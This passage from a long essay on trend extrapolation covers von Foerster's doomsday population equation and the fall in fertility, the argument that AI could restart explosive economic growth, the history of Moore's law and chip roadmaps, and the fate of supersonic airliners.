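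Von Foerster and colleagues called their 1962 contribution *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. To project is to work out what follows from an assumption, whereas to forecast is also to claim that the assumption will hold. The doomsday equation is unobjectionable as a projection. But if it is only a projection, its good fit to the past, which von Foerster and colleagues had emphasized, gives no reason to expect any particular future. The demographers' own method did better. In 1958 the United Nations projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

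### Ahead of schedule, then far behind

| Date | Fitted formula, in billions | Recorded or projected population, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Mid-1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Mid-1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 1 July 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

The last population figure is the UN's projection, which StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) gives as 8.30 billion.

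For decades the equation seemed to predict population well. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists a 1975 letter to *Science* by the mathematician James Serrin, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and his own 1987 letter, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Both titles were fair, since population was about 12 per cent above the curve in 1974 and 6 per cent above it in 1987. Willms's 2010 conference abstract, *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says population was still ahead in 1994, although by the published constants it was about level with the curve by then.

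The size of a population is slow to show a change in growth, however. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) puts the peak of the world's growth rate at 2.1 per cent, in 1968. On the curve, the rate should have reached 2.5 per cent by 1987, but the world had taken 13 years to go from four billion people to five, an average of only 1.7 per cent a year. Growth was already slower than the equation predicted when Umpleby wrote, and the population was still above the curve only because it had started above it. A plot of the growth rate would have shown the break at least a decade before it appeared in the total. The total kept rising because the world's population was so young. *Population Question Revisited* (Moffett, 1994) explains that poor countries had a disproportionate number of young people, who went on to have children.

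The UN estimates that the population reached eight billion on 15 November 2022, a date that DataReportal's *Digital 2026* repeats. The formula gives 45 billion for that week. A forecaster in 1974 who knew only that the latest billion had taken 14 years, and assumed that pace would continue, would have predicted about 7.4 billion for 2022. Kurzweil warns against this kind of linear extrapolation, but here it is much more accurate than the accelerating curve.

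### Why families became smaller

At the birth rates of the early 1960s, women had about five children on average. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, a summary of UN figures from 2024, gives 3.3 for 1990 and 2.3 now, with more than half of all countries below 2.1. The world has reached roughly the family size that von Foerster and colleagues wanted without a peoplo-stat.

Part of the explanation is that parents came to want fewer children. When most children survive, a couple needs fewer births to raise the family it wants. When people move to cities and schooling becomes normal, a child costs more and earns less. Women with more schooling have fewer children in almost every country, but this correlation exaggerates the effect of schooling because families that educate their daughters often differ in other ways.

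Contraception made it easier to act on these wishes, and unusually good evidence of how much it added comes from Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh. From 1977, health workers there took contraceptives and basic health care from door to door in about half of 141 villages. By 1982, fertility in those villages was about 15 per cent lower than in the others, a large effect for one programme, and a gap of that size persisted into the 1990s. But fertility also fell a long way in the other villages, so easier access to contraceptives accounted for only part of the decline.

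Some governments also used coercion to lower birth rates. *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health* recounts that in 1966 President Lyndon Johnson sent India wheat to avert a famine, on condition that the country speed up its family planning campaign. Ten years later, during a state of emergency, Indian officials sterilised about eight million people in a year, many of them under duress. China introduced its one-child policy around 1980. By then, Chinese fertility had fallen from nearly six children per woman to fewer than three during an earlier campaign for late marriage and small families. That campaign also put couples under heavy pressure.

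Coercion must account for some of the worldwide decline, because so many people live in India and China, but it can't account for most of it. Brazil never had a national programme to limit births, yet its fertility fell from about six children per woman to below two. The decline also continued past the point where governments wanted it to stop. South Korea, Japan and now China have spent heavily on persuading people to have more children, with little success. If governments had controlled the decline, they should have found it easier to reverse.

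### Choice or another regularity

A determinist can reply that all this was as predictable as the hyperbola. Death rates fall, people move to cities, and a generation or two later they have small families. Demographers call this pattern the *demographic transition* and had described it from European history well before 1960. On this view, vaccines, tractors and the contraceptive pill ended the population explosion, and couples merely carried out the change.

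The pattern is real, but its timing varied widely. French couples were already having fewer children around 1800, when most of them were peasants. In England, which industrialised first, the lasting decline began only in the 1870s. Religion, inheritance customs and what the neighbours thought acceptable seem to have mattered at least as much as machinery. Even a regular pattern doesn't show that people had no choice.

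The fall in fertility is probably the largest known case of bottom-up agency defeating an extrapolated trend. But it is an awkward example for anyone who hopes to steer technology, because no one had to intend the effect on the world's population. Couples who stopped at two children were thinking of rent, school fees, their health or their freedom, and hardly any did so to avert a doomsday in 2026.

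### One curve or several

The doomsday equation was also less of a general law than it looked in 1960. Yakovenko plotted 1/N, where N is world population, from 10,000 BC to 2023. Hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line on such a plot, and population becomes infinite where the line reaches zero. The recent line reaches zero in 2030, close to the original date of 2026, but the fast growth behind it began only around 1700. Before then, population grew much more slowly, on a trend that extrapolates to infinity in 3130. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

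This undermines the 1960 article's claim that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years. On Yakovenko's fit, a forecaster before 1700 who extended the trend perfectly would have missed 2026 by about eleven centuries, because industry hadn't yet changed the trend.

After 2000 the data also depart from Yakovenko's line. He bends the curve to avoid infinity, so that population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then falls as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062. The UN's figure for 2026 is already above that peak. The World Bank figures Yakovenko used run slightly lower, but they stood at 8.06 billion in 2023 and the world adds about 70 million people a year, so they have probably passed it too. The predicted fall is even harder to believe. About 60 million people die each year, so even with no births the world would need three or four decades to lose 2.4 billion people.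 The steep fall comes from Yakovenko's formula, which is nearly symmetrical around 2030. The UN expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

### From population to a technological singularity

The blogger Scott Alexander connected the equation with the technological singularity in a 2019 essay, *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*. For most of history, more people meant more inventors, better techniques and more food, and the food supported more people. This kind of loop produces hyperbolic growth. The loop broke when richer societies stopped having more children as their output grew. In Alexander's view, humanity had been on course for a singularity until then.

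Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a model of the same idea for gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In his simple example, output depends on four inputs, which are labour, capital, skills and technology. Each input starts at 1, and so does yearly output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and better technology doubles it again, to 4. People now have four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows by 4, from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36. One more round takes it to 1,764. Output is the square of each input, and each input grows by the amount of output, so an input grows in proportion to its own square, which is the rule behind the doomsday equation. Robert Solow's standard model of growth avoids the explosion by assuming that labour and technology grow at fixed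 rates, whatever the economy produces.

Roodman then added random shocks to the model and fitted it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Output becomes infinite in nearly all of the model's possible futures, with a median date of 2047 and a margin of 16 years either way. He doesn't take this literally, and his own checks give reasons not to. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was well above what the model predicted from earlier data, and since 1990 it has been persistently below. If the model were right, its errors would not come in runs like that.

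A curve can fit past data closely and still give a wrong forecast. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) includes a simple hyperbola for world output between AD 1 and 1973 that accounts for 99.56 per cent of the variation but reaches infinity in 1987. The paper's preferred model is a steeper type of hyperbola, which fits better, but most forecasters who didn't know what happened next would accept the simple one.

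### Whether AI could close the loop again

Alexander noted that his explanation also suggests how the singularity could still happen. If machines can do research, a society can have more inventors without having more children. It can spend its output on computers, which produce ideas that raise output and help pay for more computers. Roodman also considers AI the most likely route to another economic explosion, but one that stays finite, because real innovations take time to spread and natural resources may run down.

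Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, makes the fullest case. He has to explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years, when hyperbolic growth would have accelerated. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he answers that if ideas become harder to find, keeping growth steady takes a growing number of researchers. Growth accelerates only if extra output also leads to extra people, which stopped happening in rich countries. The same theory thus covers the long acceleration, the steady growth since and a possible explosion, which he defines as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year. At that rate output would double in under three years, compared with 19 years for the latest doubling by Roodman's figures.

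This is a better argument than extending Roodman's curve to 2047, because it explains why the trend broke and what would have to happen for it to return. That condition is demanding, since machines would have to replace people in nearly all research and production, and any essential task that still needed a person would hold back the rest. Explaining past growth with a feedback loop also doesn't show that the loop will resume.

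Whether people could break it again is harder to judge. Parents in the 1960s could have a small family without a rival taking their place. A company that stops turning its revenue into more computing power may lose its customers to one that doesn't, so private restraint would probably achieve less than it did with births. But a few firms and governments are far easier to count, tax and regulate than a billion couples, so a peoplo-stat, which proved unnecessary for births, might be more practical for machines.

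## Moore's law as a forecast and as a plan

Chip companies have spent many billions of dollars to stay on the curve that the chemist Gordon Moore drew in 1965, whereas people did not have children to keep world population on von Foerster's curve. The trend has lasted much longer than Moore expected, and both determinists and their opponents cite it as evidence for their views.

### What Moore predicted

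In 1965 Moore ran the research laboratory of Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian maker of integrated circuits, which put many transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also makes it more likely that a defect will ruin the circuit. The cost per component therefore falls at first and later rises. At that time it was lowest at about 50 components per chip.

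That number had roughly doubled every year. Moore saw no reason why it should not continue to do so for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. The evidence was thin, since his trend line ran through only five points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. But he had checked that 65,000 components would fit on a quarter of a square inch, using lines no finer than manufacturers could already make. He thought manufacturers could improve yields through engineering effort alone, and would need only as much of it as would pay for itself.

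Others in the industry were also making forecasts. In The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, Kevin Kelly reproduces Moore's memories of a 1964 panel where executives looked about ten years ahead. One forecast that the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year, another that a silicon wafer would hold 250,000 gates, and a third that a finished wafer would cost $10. Together, these forecasts implied that the whole industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year, at a total cost of $30,000. Moore had thought the 250,000 figure ridiculous, but the industry achieved it. The worst forecast was the 750 million, which was far too low because the executives had underestimated how many gates people would want.

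Moore's own forecast was close. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the decade instead of the ten he predicted, so he overestimated by a factor of about two. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes him as later saying he was just trying to get across that the technology had a future.

### From one year to two

Moore had co-founded Intel by the time he wrote *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), which divided the growth since 1959 into its causes. Sixteen yearly doublings made a factor of about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, together a factor of 640. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", meaning that engineers had learned to waste less of the surface on insulation and wiring.

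Moore believed that the gains from cleverness had nearly run out, with at most another factor of four to come. Without cleverness, the other two causes would have produced just over nine doublings in 16 years, or about one every 20 months. He suggested that the pace might slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

Over ten years, this correction reduces the expected growth from a factor of 1,024 to a factor of 32. In *Establishing Moore's Law* (2006), the management researcher Ethan Mollick measured memory chips and found a slightly slower pace still.

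| Doubling time | Growth in ten years | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1,024 times | Moore's 1965 forecast |
| 18 months | about 100 times | Popular accounts |
| 24 months | 32 times | Moore's 1975 revision |
| 26 months | about 25 times | Mollick's data on memory chips, late 1970s to mid-1990s |

Mollick asked several writers where the 18-month figure came from, and none could trace it. He argues that Moore's law looks accurate partly because people kept redefining it. In 1965 it described the number of components per chip at which each component cost the least. By the early 1980s it described the density of memory chips, and later it also covered the speed of processors.

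Even when Moore revised his forecast in 1975, he got the new, slower growth rate right for the wrong reason. He expected a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, to use up the remaining gains from cleverer design by about 1980, after which growth would slow. The device failed commercially because natural background radiation disturbed it, so the slowdown came almost at once and chips had fewer components than he had forecast.

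Mollick also noticed that Moore's 1975 graph has no points between 1965 and 1968. Moore was plotting the limit of what was possible, not the chips that companies typically sold, and he explained in 1979 that it had been hard to find any product from those years that came close to that limit. But in 1977 his partner Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in *Science* and *Scientific American* without this qualification, and readers saw almost twenty years of unbroken growth. This is a mild case of the selective plotting that Lanier complained about.

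The growth was real but less regular than its reputation suggests. Kelly calls the line "eerily mechanical", but Mollick's 26-month trend accounts for only 76 per cent of the variation among 43 memory chips. The regularity that determinists rely on comes partly from how people drew the line.

### Speed and cost went their own ways

Moore's law counts components, but buyers care about what a computer can do and how much it costs. For several decades these improved together. Moore said that "By making things smaller, everything gets better simultaneously", and the reason lies in how much heat a chip gives off:

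power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Capacitance is roughly the amount of charge that a transistor needs for each volt. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, to 70 per cent, its capacitance also falls to 70 per cent, the square of the voltage falls to 49 per cent, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its power is proportional to the product of these three, so it falls to 49 per cent. The transistor also takes up 49 per cent of the old area, so the chip can hold twice as many, all running faster, without getting hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out these rules in 1974.

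The rules stopped working in the mid-2000s. At low voltages a transistor leaks current even when it is off, so designers could no longer reduce the voltage at each step. In 2004 Intel sold a processor that ran at 3.8 gigahertz and cancelled its plans for a 4-gigahertz one. Twenty years later its fastest desktop chip could reach 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts. If clock speed had doubled every two years, it would have reached nearly 3,900 gigahertz by then. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, which helps only with work that programmers can divide up.

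Performance and component count had never grown at exactly the same rate. Intel's 486 processor went from 20 million instructions per second in 1989 to 41 million in 1991 with the same number of transistors, thanks to better design. Our World in Data reports that transistor counts have doubled about every two years for more than half a century, while the computing capacity of computers doubled every year and a half between 1975 and 2009. Over those 34 years, doubling every two years gives growth of about 130,000 times, and doubling every year and a half gives nearly seven million times.

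Moore originally wrote about cost per transistor, and Intel's *Press Kit* still defines the law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". That cost fell steeply for decades. Some industry estimates show it barely falling since about 2012, because finer patterns need more manufacturing steps and more expensive machines, although chip makers have disputed this. Growth in computing per dollar has slowed less, since engineers can also save money by designing chips for particular tasks. The research group Epoch found that computing per dollar doubled about every two and a half years for graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021.

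These differences matter for forecasts based on Moore's law. Kurzweil's dates, for example, depend on computing per dollar, which no one can predict from transistor counts alone.

### How a forecast can make itself true

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie complained in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that economists and sociologists treated Moore's law as a "natural trajectory" and studied its effects but rarely its causes. He suggested that such trajectories last partly because people believe they will last. Engineers and investors put their effort into the path they expect to succeed and neglect the alternatives, which then fall further behind.

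Carver Mead, the engineer who gave Moore's law its name, thought the same. Kelly quotes him as saying that "it's not a law of physics, it's about human belief". Moore himself said in 1996 that the law had become more or less self-fulfilling, because everyone in the industry knew that a company that didn't keep to the predicted pace would fall behind.

Mollick describes how this worked in the market for memory chips. The cost of making a chip fell quickly as a company made more of them, so the first company to reach the market could cut prices while latecomers still had high costs. Until the late 1970s, nearly all the competitors were American. If most of them had trouble with a new chip, the whole industry got it later.

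Then Japanese companies entered the market. Between 1976 and 1979 their government spent a quarter of a billion dollars on a joint research programme, covering about 40 per cent of its cost. For the next generation of memory, the 64K chip, most American firms tried to get ahead by developing methods they would also need for the generation after it, but they ran into unexpected problems. The Japanese companies improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier, and by 1983 they had three quarters of the world market for this kind of memory.

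Mollick believes that without Japanese companies, the 64K chip would have come late and the curve would have flattened. The episode also shows why the pace was so steady. Companies lost customers if they fell behind or if they tried to move too far ahead and got stuck.

This is good evidence that rivalry kept the industry on pace with Moore's law, but weaker evidence that belief in the law did. Competing companies will hurry whether or not anyone has published a forecast. A shared forecast has the more specific effect of letting companies expect the same speed from one another, so each can judge how much improvement is enough.

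### The roadmaps

A chip maker can't keep up the pace alone, because it buys its lenses, chemicals and machines from other companies. If Intel planned a new generation of chips for a certain year and the chemicals weren't ready, its own laboratories could do little. The historian Christophe Lécuyer argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) that Moore and his closest associates promoted the law for this reason. They also used it to sell chips and outcompete other firms, and they helped set up the industry's technology roadmaps.

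The American Semiconductor Industry Association organised the first roadmap in the early 1990s. By the end of the decade it had become the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, with partners in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Committees of engineers worked backwards from the expected pace to list the line widths, materials and defect rates that manufacturers would need in each coming year. They coloured a target red if nobody knew how to meet it, so that suppliers and universities could see which problems to work on.

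Kelly quotes Raj Gupta, who ran the chemical company Rohm and Haas, as saying that the roadmap specified how well new materials had to perform "and by which date". IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* compares the law to legislation. Many companies depend on one another but can't see each other's work, so they need a common target. Customers paid for the improvement in chips by replacing their computers, but the article adds that most people have little say in the target, and only an indirect one.

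The roadmap could also change the pace. Moore recalled that "we changed the slope" when companies recognised that they were introducing a new manufacturing process every three years and moved to every two years to get ahead of the competition.

The international roadmap ended in 2016, when its organisers published the last edition. One reason was that fewer companies were left to coordinate. More than twenty had made the most advanced chips at the start of the century, but by 2016 only four did, and each could make its own arrangements with suppliers. Another was that the companies no longer wanted the same thing. A telephone needs a chip that saves its battery, while a data centre needs one that moves a lot of data, and shrinking transistors alone no longer met both needs. The last edition forecast that after 2021 it would no longer be economical to make transistors smaller, and that manufacturers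 would stack them instead. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers started a broader successor, which starts from what computers are used for.

### The case for determinism

Paul Ceruzzi, a historian at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, drew the opposite conclusion from the curve. Ceruzzi (2005), in *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism*, challenged his colleagues to explain it, and he repeated the challenge three years later in the IT History Society post *Moore's Law Again, and a (Possibly) Naked Emperor*. Historians of technology generally hold that politics and culture shape technical change. If so, a war or a recession should affect it. Yet Ceruzzi could not find any of the world's enormous upheavals since 1960 in the curve of chip density, and he admitted that Moore's law unnerved him.

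Kelly adds three arguments against the self-fulfilling explanation. Some trends began before anyone could plan by them. The density of magnetic storage had been growing exponentially since 1956, decades before anyone named its law, and Kurzweil traces the price of computing back to 1900. Reviewers also told the biophysicist Rob Carlson that they knew of no evidence for the exponential fall in the cost of reading DNA, even while the cost was falling. Finally, belief isn't enough. Investors would have loved batteries to improve as fast as chips, but they didn't. (Kelly also used solar panels as an example, which was unlucky, because their price later fell very steeply.)

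The argument about batteries is the strongest of these. Engineers could repeatedly double the number of transistors on a chip because a transistor works just as well when it is tiny. A battery stores energy in its material, so a smaller one holds less. Physics therefore made rapid progress possible for transistors but not for batteries, whatever people believed.

But Kelly also provides some of the best evidence that people set the pace. IBM held the important patents on hard disks and for 35 years improved their density by about 25 per cent a year, which kept its profits high. When competitors with smaller disks began to improve faster, IBM decided in 1990 to move to 60 per cent a year, although the nature of magnetism hadn't changed. By the late 1990s the industry was exceeding 100 per cent a year.

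Ceruzzi's evidence also has a gap, because a curve of chip density shows what the industry produced but not what it took to produce it. The curve could be steady because outside conditions had no effect on it, or because the industry worked harder when progress became more difficult. The curve would look the same in both cases, so it makes sense to look at the industry's inputs too.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

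Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, examined the equivalent of that bill. As the blog Nintil explains, they took familiar trends as given and asked how much it cost to keep them going. They used a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

A doubling of chip density every two years is a constant growth rate of about 35 per cent a year. If the number of researchers rises while that rate stays the same, each researcher must be contributing less to it.

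Bloom and his co-authors added up what the main chip makers and equipment suppliers spent on research each year, using patents to estimate the relevant share for companies that also made other things. They then divided each year's total by what a highly skilled worker earned that year. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, not a count of people in laboratories, so it also includes spending on equipment. By this measure, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s to achieve the same doubling.

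The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the corresponding fall in productivity as 6.8 per cent a year. At that rate productivity halves about every ten years, so the industry has to double its research effort each decade to keep the same pace. If this continued for another 43 years, the industry would need more than 300 times the research effort of the early 1970s.

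The estimate is rough because companies also spend research money on designing processors and writing software, which does not make transistors smaller. If that share of their budgets grew, the true increase was less than 18-fold. But that share would have had to grow enormously to account for the whole rise.

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, a chip is more than 30 million times as dense as at the start. The next doubling adds as many transistors as all the earlier ones together, so it takes more people, as one would expect. This is a fair point about how to measure ideas, and researchers today do add far more transistors per head than those of 1971. But it doesn't help someone extrapolating the curve, which stays straight on a logarithmic scale only if the industry keeps doubling the total.

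These figures meet much of Ceruzzi's challenge. The curve stayed straight because companies kept spending more to keep it that way. A determinist can still ask why they spent just enough, year after year. One reason is that cheaper chips attracted more buyers, whose money paid for more research. The other is that companies knew from the roadmaps what the industry expected of them, and the American firms had learned from the 64K chip how expensive it could be to aim further ahead.

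Ceruzzi never claimed to have refuted the social construction of technology. In the 2008 post he said that his argument had been provocative and that he didn't believe it himself. His colleague Thomas Misa has looked for a position between determinism and social construction. Misa (2019) divides history into eras whose economic and political structures foster some technologies and not others. He dates Moore's law from 1975 to 2005, ending about when clock speeds stopped rising.

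### Chips in 2026

Moore's three causes of growth are still useful for understanding the industry, but their relative importance has changed. Chips can hardly get any larger, because the machines that print them can expose only about 860 square millimetres at a time, and the biggest chips are already close to that size.

The lines on chips are still getting finer, but slowly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its "2-nanometre" chips at the end of 2025, three years after its first 3-nanometre ones. These names no longer measure any part of the transistor. TSMC promised that a typical chip would be at least 15 per cent denser than one made with an improved version of the 3-nanometre process. At 15 per cent every three years, density would take about 15 years to double.

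In 1975 Moore wrote that the industry was still far from the limits set by the atomic structure of matter. It is much closer now. In the newest transistors, current flows through sheets of silicon about five nanometres thick, or a few dozen layers of atoms. The gate that switches the current surrounds each sheet, because otherwise too much would leak through.

Much of the growth in transistor counts now comes from clever design, which Moore thought was almost exhausted as a source. Engineers stack memory cells in hundreds of layers and join several chips so closely that they behave like one. Nvidia's largest processor had 54 billion transistors in 2020, and its successor in 2024 had 208 billion, nearly four times as many, which is in line with Moore's revised law. But the 2024 processor consists of two chips with 104 billion transistors each, so the number per chip did not quite double in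 those four years.

Whether Moore's law still holds depends, as it always has, on what is being counted. In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared it dead while defending the price of his new graphics cards. Within a week Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, who wanted other companies to have their chips made in Intel's factories, said it was alive and well.

### Who could have stopped it

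No single chip maker could have stopped the trend by deciding it was moving too fast. GlobalFoundries, one of the few companies still making advanced chips, stopped trying to keep up in 2018 because the next generation cost too much. TSMC, Samsung and Intel carried on, and GlobalFoundries' customers bought from them. The people who ran these companies made choices, but each had good reason to expect that refusing to continue would only send business to a competitor.

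That argument is weaker for a supplier without rivals. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. If it had stopped improving them, the whole industry would have slowed, though ASML would have given up most of its growth.

Governments have more freedom to refuse, because they don't lose customers by doing so. From 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, kept ASML from selling its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC made 7-nanometre chips with older equipment, but they did not appear in a phone until 2023, about five years after TSMC had begun producing 7-nanometre chips. As intended, the controls delayed China but did not slow the most advanced chipmaking elsewhere.

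Moore's law thus reflects choices that companies made within physical limits. Physics made smaller transistors better and limits how small they can get. Companies set the pace by watching one another, agreeing on targets and spending more on each successive doubling. A forecaster in 2026 would learn more about the future of Moore's law from research budgets and the number of firms still competing to make smaller transistors than from one more transistor count.

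## Supersonic passenger flight

Airliner speeds once followed a trend almost as steady as the chip industry's. An airliner of the late 1920s flew at about 100 mph, and the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, flew at about 560. Speed had doubled roughly every 12 years. Airliners still fly at about 560 mph today. If the trend had continued, they would now fly at about 28,000 mph, faster than a satellite in low orbit.

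The trend pointed to the next doubling of airliner speed, to 1,350 mph, by about 1973, and Concorde began carrying passengers at that speed in 1976. Extrapolation was therefore a fairly good guide to what engineers could build, but a poor one to how people would travel.

### Near-infinite speed by 1982

G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer and science fiction writer, drew a more ambitious curve. *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (Stine, 1961) plots the fastest speed people had reached by any means, from walking at 4 mph through horses, ships and trains to the aeroplane, which went from 30 mph in 1903 to twice the speed of sound in the early 1950s. The curve bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale. Stine concluded that people would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", and worried that this might be too conservative.

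Stine credited the idea to the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. By his account, its officers drew a speed curve in 1953 and predicted from it that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity late in 1957, as Sputnik did. Stine told this story after the launch, so it is weak evidence that the curve worked so well. Some of his own data points are also doubtful. He had ships reaching 40 mph by 1800, but the fastest clippers reached only about 25 mph half a century later.

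Stine anticipated much of Kurzweil's argument. He noticed that the speed of each kind of vehicle levelled off in an S-curve, and that a new kind then took over. To continue the trend he needed a successor to the rocket, but he admitted he had no idea what it would be. He inferred from the curve that a scientific breakthrough must be coming, even though the curve could continue only if the breakthrough came.

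In 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached about 24,800 mph, and nobody has gone appreciably faster since, although the physical limit, the speed of light, is about 27,000 times higher. The writer Damien Broderick (1996) reported on a mailing list that when he asked Stine about the forecasts, Stine stood by them and replied that science fiction was *still* too conservative.

### Two governments build, one stops

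Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde together. Their treaty had no exit clause, and when a new British government wanted to cancel the project in 1964, it found that France could claim damages. The project survived partly because of this legal commitment, which the two governments had chosen to make.

President Kennedy committed the United States to developing its own supersonic airliner in 1963. According to *Advice and Dissent*, a book about scientists' part in political disputes, the project had cost nearly a billion dollars by 1971. Boeing was designing an aircraft to carry about 300 passengers at 1,800 mph. Concorde could carry up to 130, according to EBSCO's *Concorde Flies Passengers at Supersonic Speeds*.

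Opponents objected to the cost, the noise and possible damage to the ozone layer. Congress took about six months to decide. The Eno Center for Transportation's *FY 1971 DOT Appropriations Act* (2023) covers the first round, in which the Senate voted against the funding and then rejected a compromise that would have restored it. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* reported the House's reversal the following March, and Voteview, a database of congressional votes, lists the remaining votes.

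| Date | Chamber | Outcome | Votes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1970 | Senate | Against funding | 52–41 | Eno Center for Transportation |
| 18 March 1971 | House | Against funding | 215–204 | NZPA-Reuter |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate | Against funding | 51–46 | Voteview |
| 12 May 1971 | House | For reviving the project | 201–195 | Voteview |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate | Against reviving it | 58–37 | Voteview |

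In March the Senate voted against funding two prototypes at $134 million, a result that three senators could have reversed by changing sides. Time's *How the SST Died* describes President Nixon telephoning a wavering senator, John Sherman Cooper, while the vice-president stood ready to break a tie. When the House later tried to revive the project, Time reported that Boeing had laid off more than 5,000 workers, dispersed its design team and closed the factory after the defeat. Supporters would have had to reassemble the team as well as find the money.

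Such narrow votes make it hard to believe the outcome was inevitable. But Congress voted only on whether taxpayers should pay. Boeing could have continued with private money, but neither it nor any other American company did.

### The sonic boom

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves along its length. As these waves travel to the ground, they merge into two, one from the nose and one from the tail, and people below hear a bang like thunder. The boom follows the aircraft along its whole supersonic route, so a single flight from New York to Los Angeles could disturb millions of people.

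In 1964 the US government tested public tolerance of sonic booms by flying military jets over Oklahoma City for six months, producing about eight booms a day. Roughly a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with it, and thousands complained. In 1967 the physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which campaigned against supersonic airliners through newspaper advertisements and a widely read handbook.

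In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over the United States without special permission. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), which proposes replacing the ban, attributes it to the public backlash against the tests. It also explains that the agency banned supersonic speed instead of limiting the boom because researchers in 1973 could not identify a level of boom that people would find acceptable. In 1978 the FAA also required aircraft flying to or from American airports to keep their booms from reaching the coast while they were out at sea.

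This is a good example of bottom-up agency. People with no control over aircraft design protested until a regulator imposed a ban. It is less clear whether they determined the outcome for supersonic travel, because the ban came two years after Congress had ended the American project.

### Concorde in service

Concorde began commercial service on 21 January 1976 and could cross the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. Airlines had once held options on more than 70 of the aircraft, but only British Airways and Air France flew them commercially, with seven each.

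Concorde's full load of fuel was about 95 tonnes, or nearly a tonne for each of its roughly 100 passengers. It needed this much largely because the shock waves that cause the sonic boom take their energy from the fuel. At cruising speed, Concorde's wings produced about seven units of lift for each unit of drag, compared with about 17 for a Boeing 747. Its engines therefore had to push more than twice as hard as a 747's for each tonne of aircraft.

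British Airways eventually made an operating profit on Concorde by charging more than first-class fares, but taxpayers had already paid to develop it. A crash near Paris in 2000 killed 113 people, and demand for expensive seats fell after the September 2001 attacks. British Airways and Air France retired the aircraft in 2003.

### Protest, law, fuel or fares

Pan Am and TWA, the American airlines whose orders mattered most, gave up their options on Concorde at the end of January 1973. The overland ban took effect that April and the price of oil began its steep rise in October, so neither can have directly caused the decision, although both airlines had good reason to expect a ban. Pan Am said that Concorde had a shorter range, a smaller payload and higher running costs than the new wide-bodied jets.

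Fuel prices probably explain why other airlines didn't take Pan Am's place. But oil became cheap again in 1986 and stayed fairly cheap until the end of the century, yet no successor to Concorde appeared. Air & Space's *Why We Don’t Have an SST* describes an October 1986 conference at which FedEx, Northwest Airlines and the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas talked as if they were ready to start on an airliner flying at five times the speed of sound. NASA began a research programme on supersonic airliners in 1990 and closed it in 1999 without producing an airliner.

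The article rejects the usual view that supersonic travel is uneconomic, and blames politics and entrenched business interests. The ban on supersonic flight over land did restrict the market, as the Mercatus Center, which favoured repeal, argued in 2016. That made each aircraft more expensive, because manufacturers had fewer sales over which to spread the cost of development. Concorde cost more than £1 billion to develop, which is over £70 million per aircraft when spread over 14 aircraft, but would have been about £5 million when spread over 200. Permission to fly over land could therefore have greatly reduced the development cost per aircraft, though not the fuel each passenger needed.

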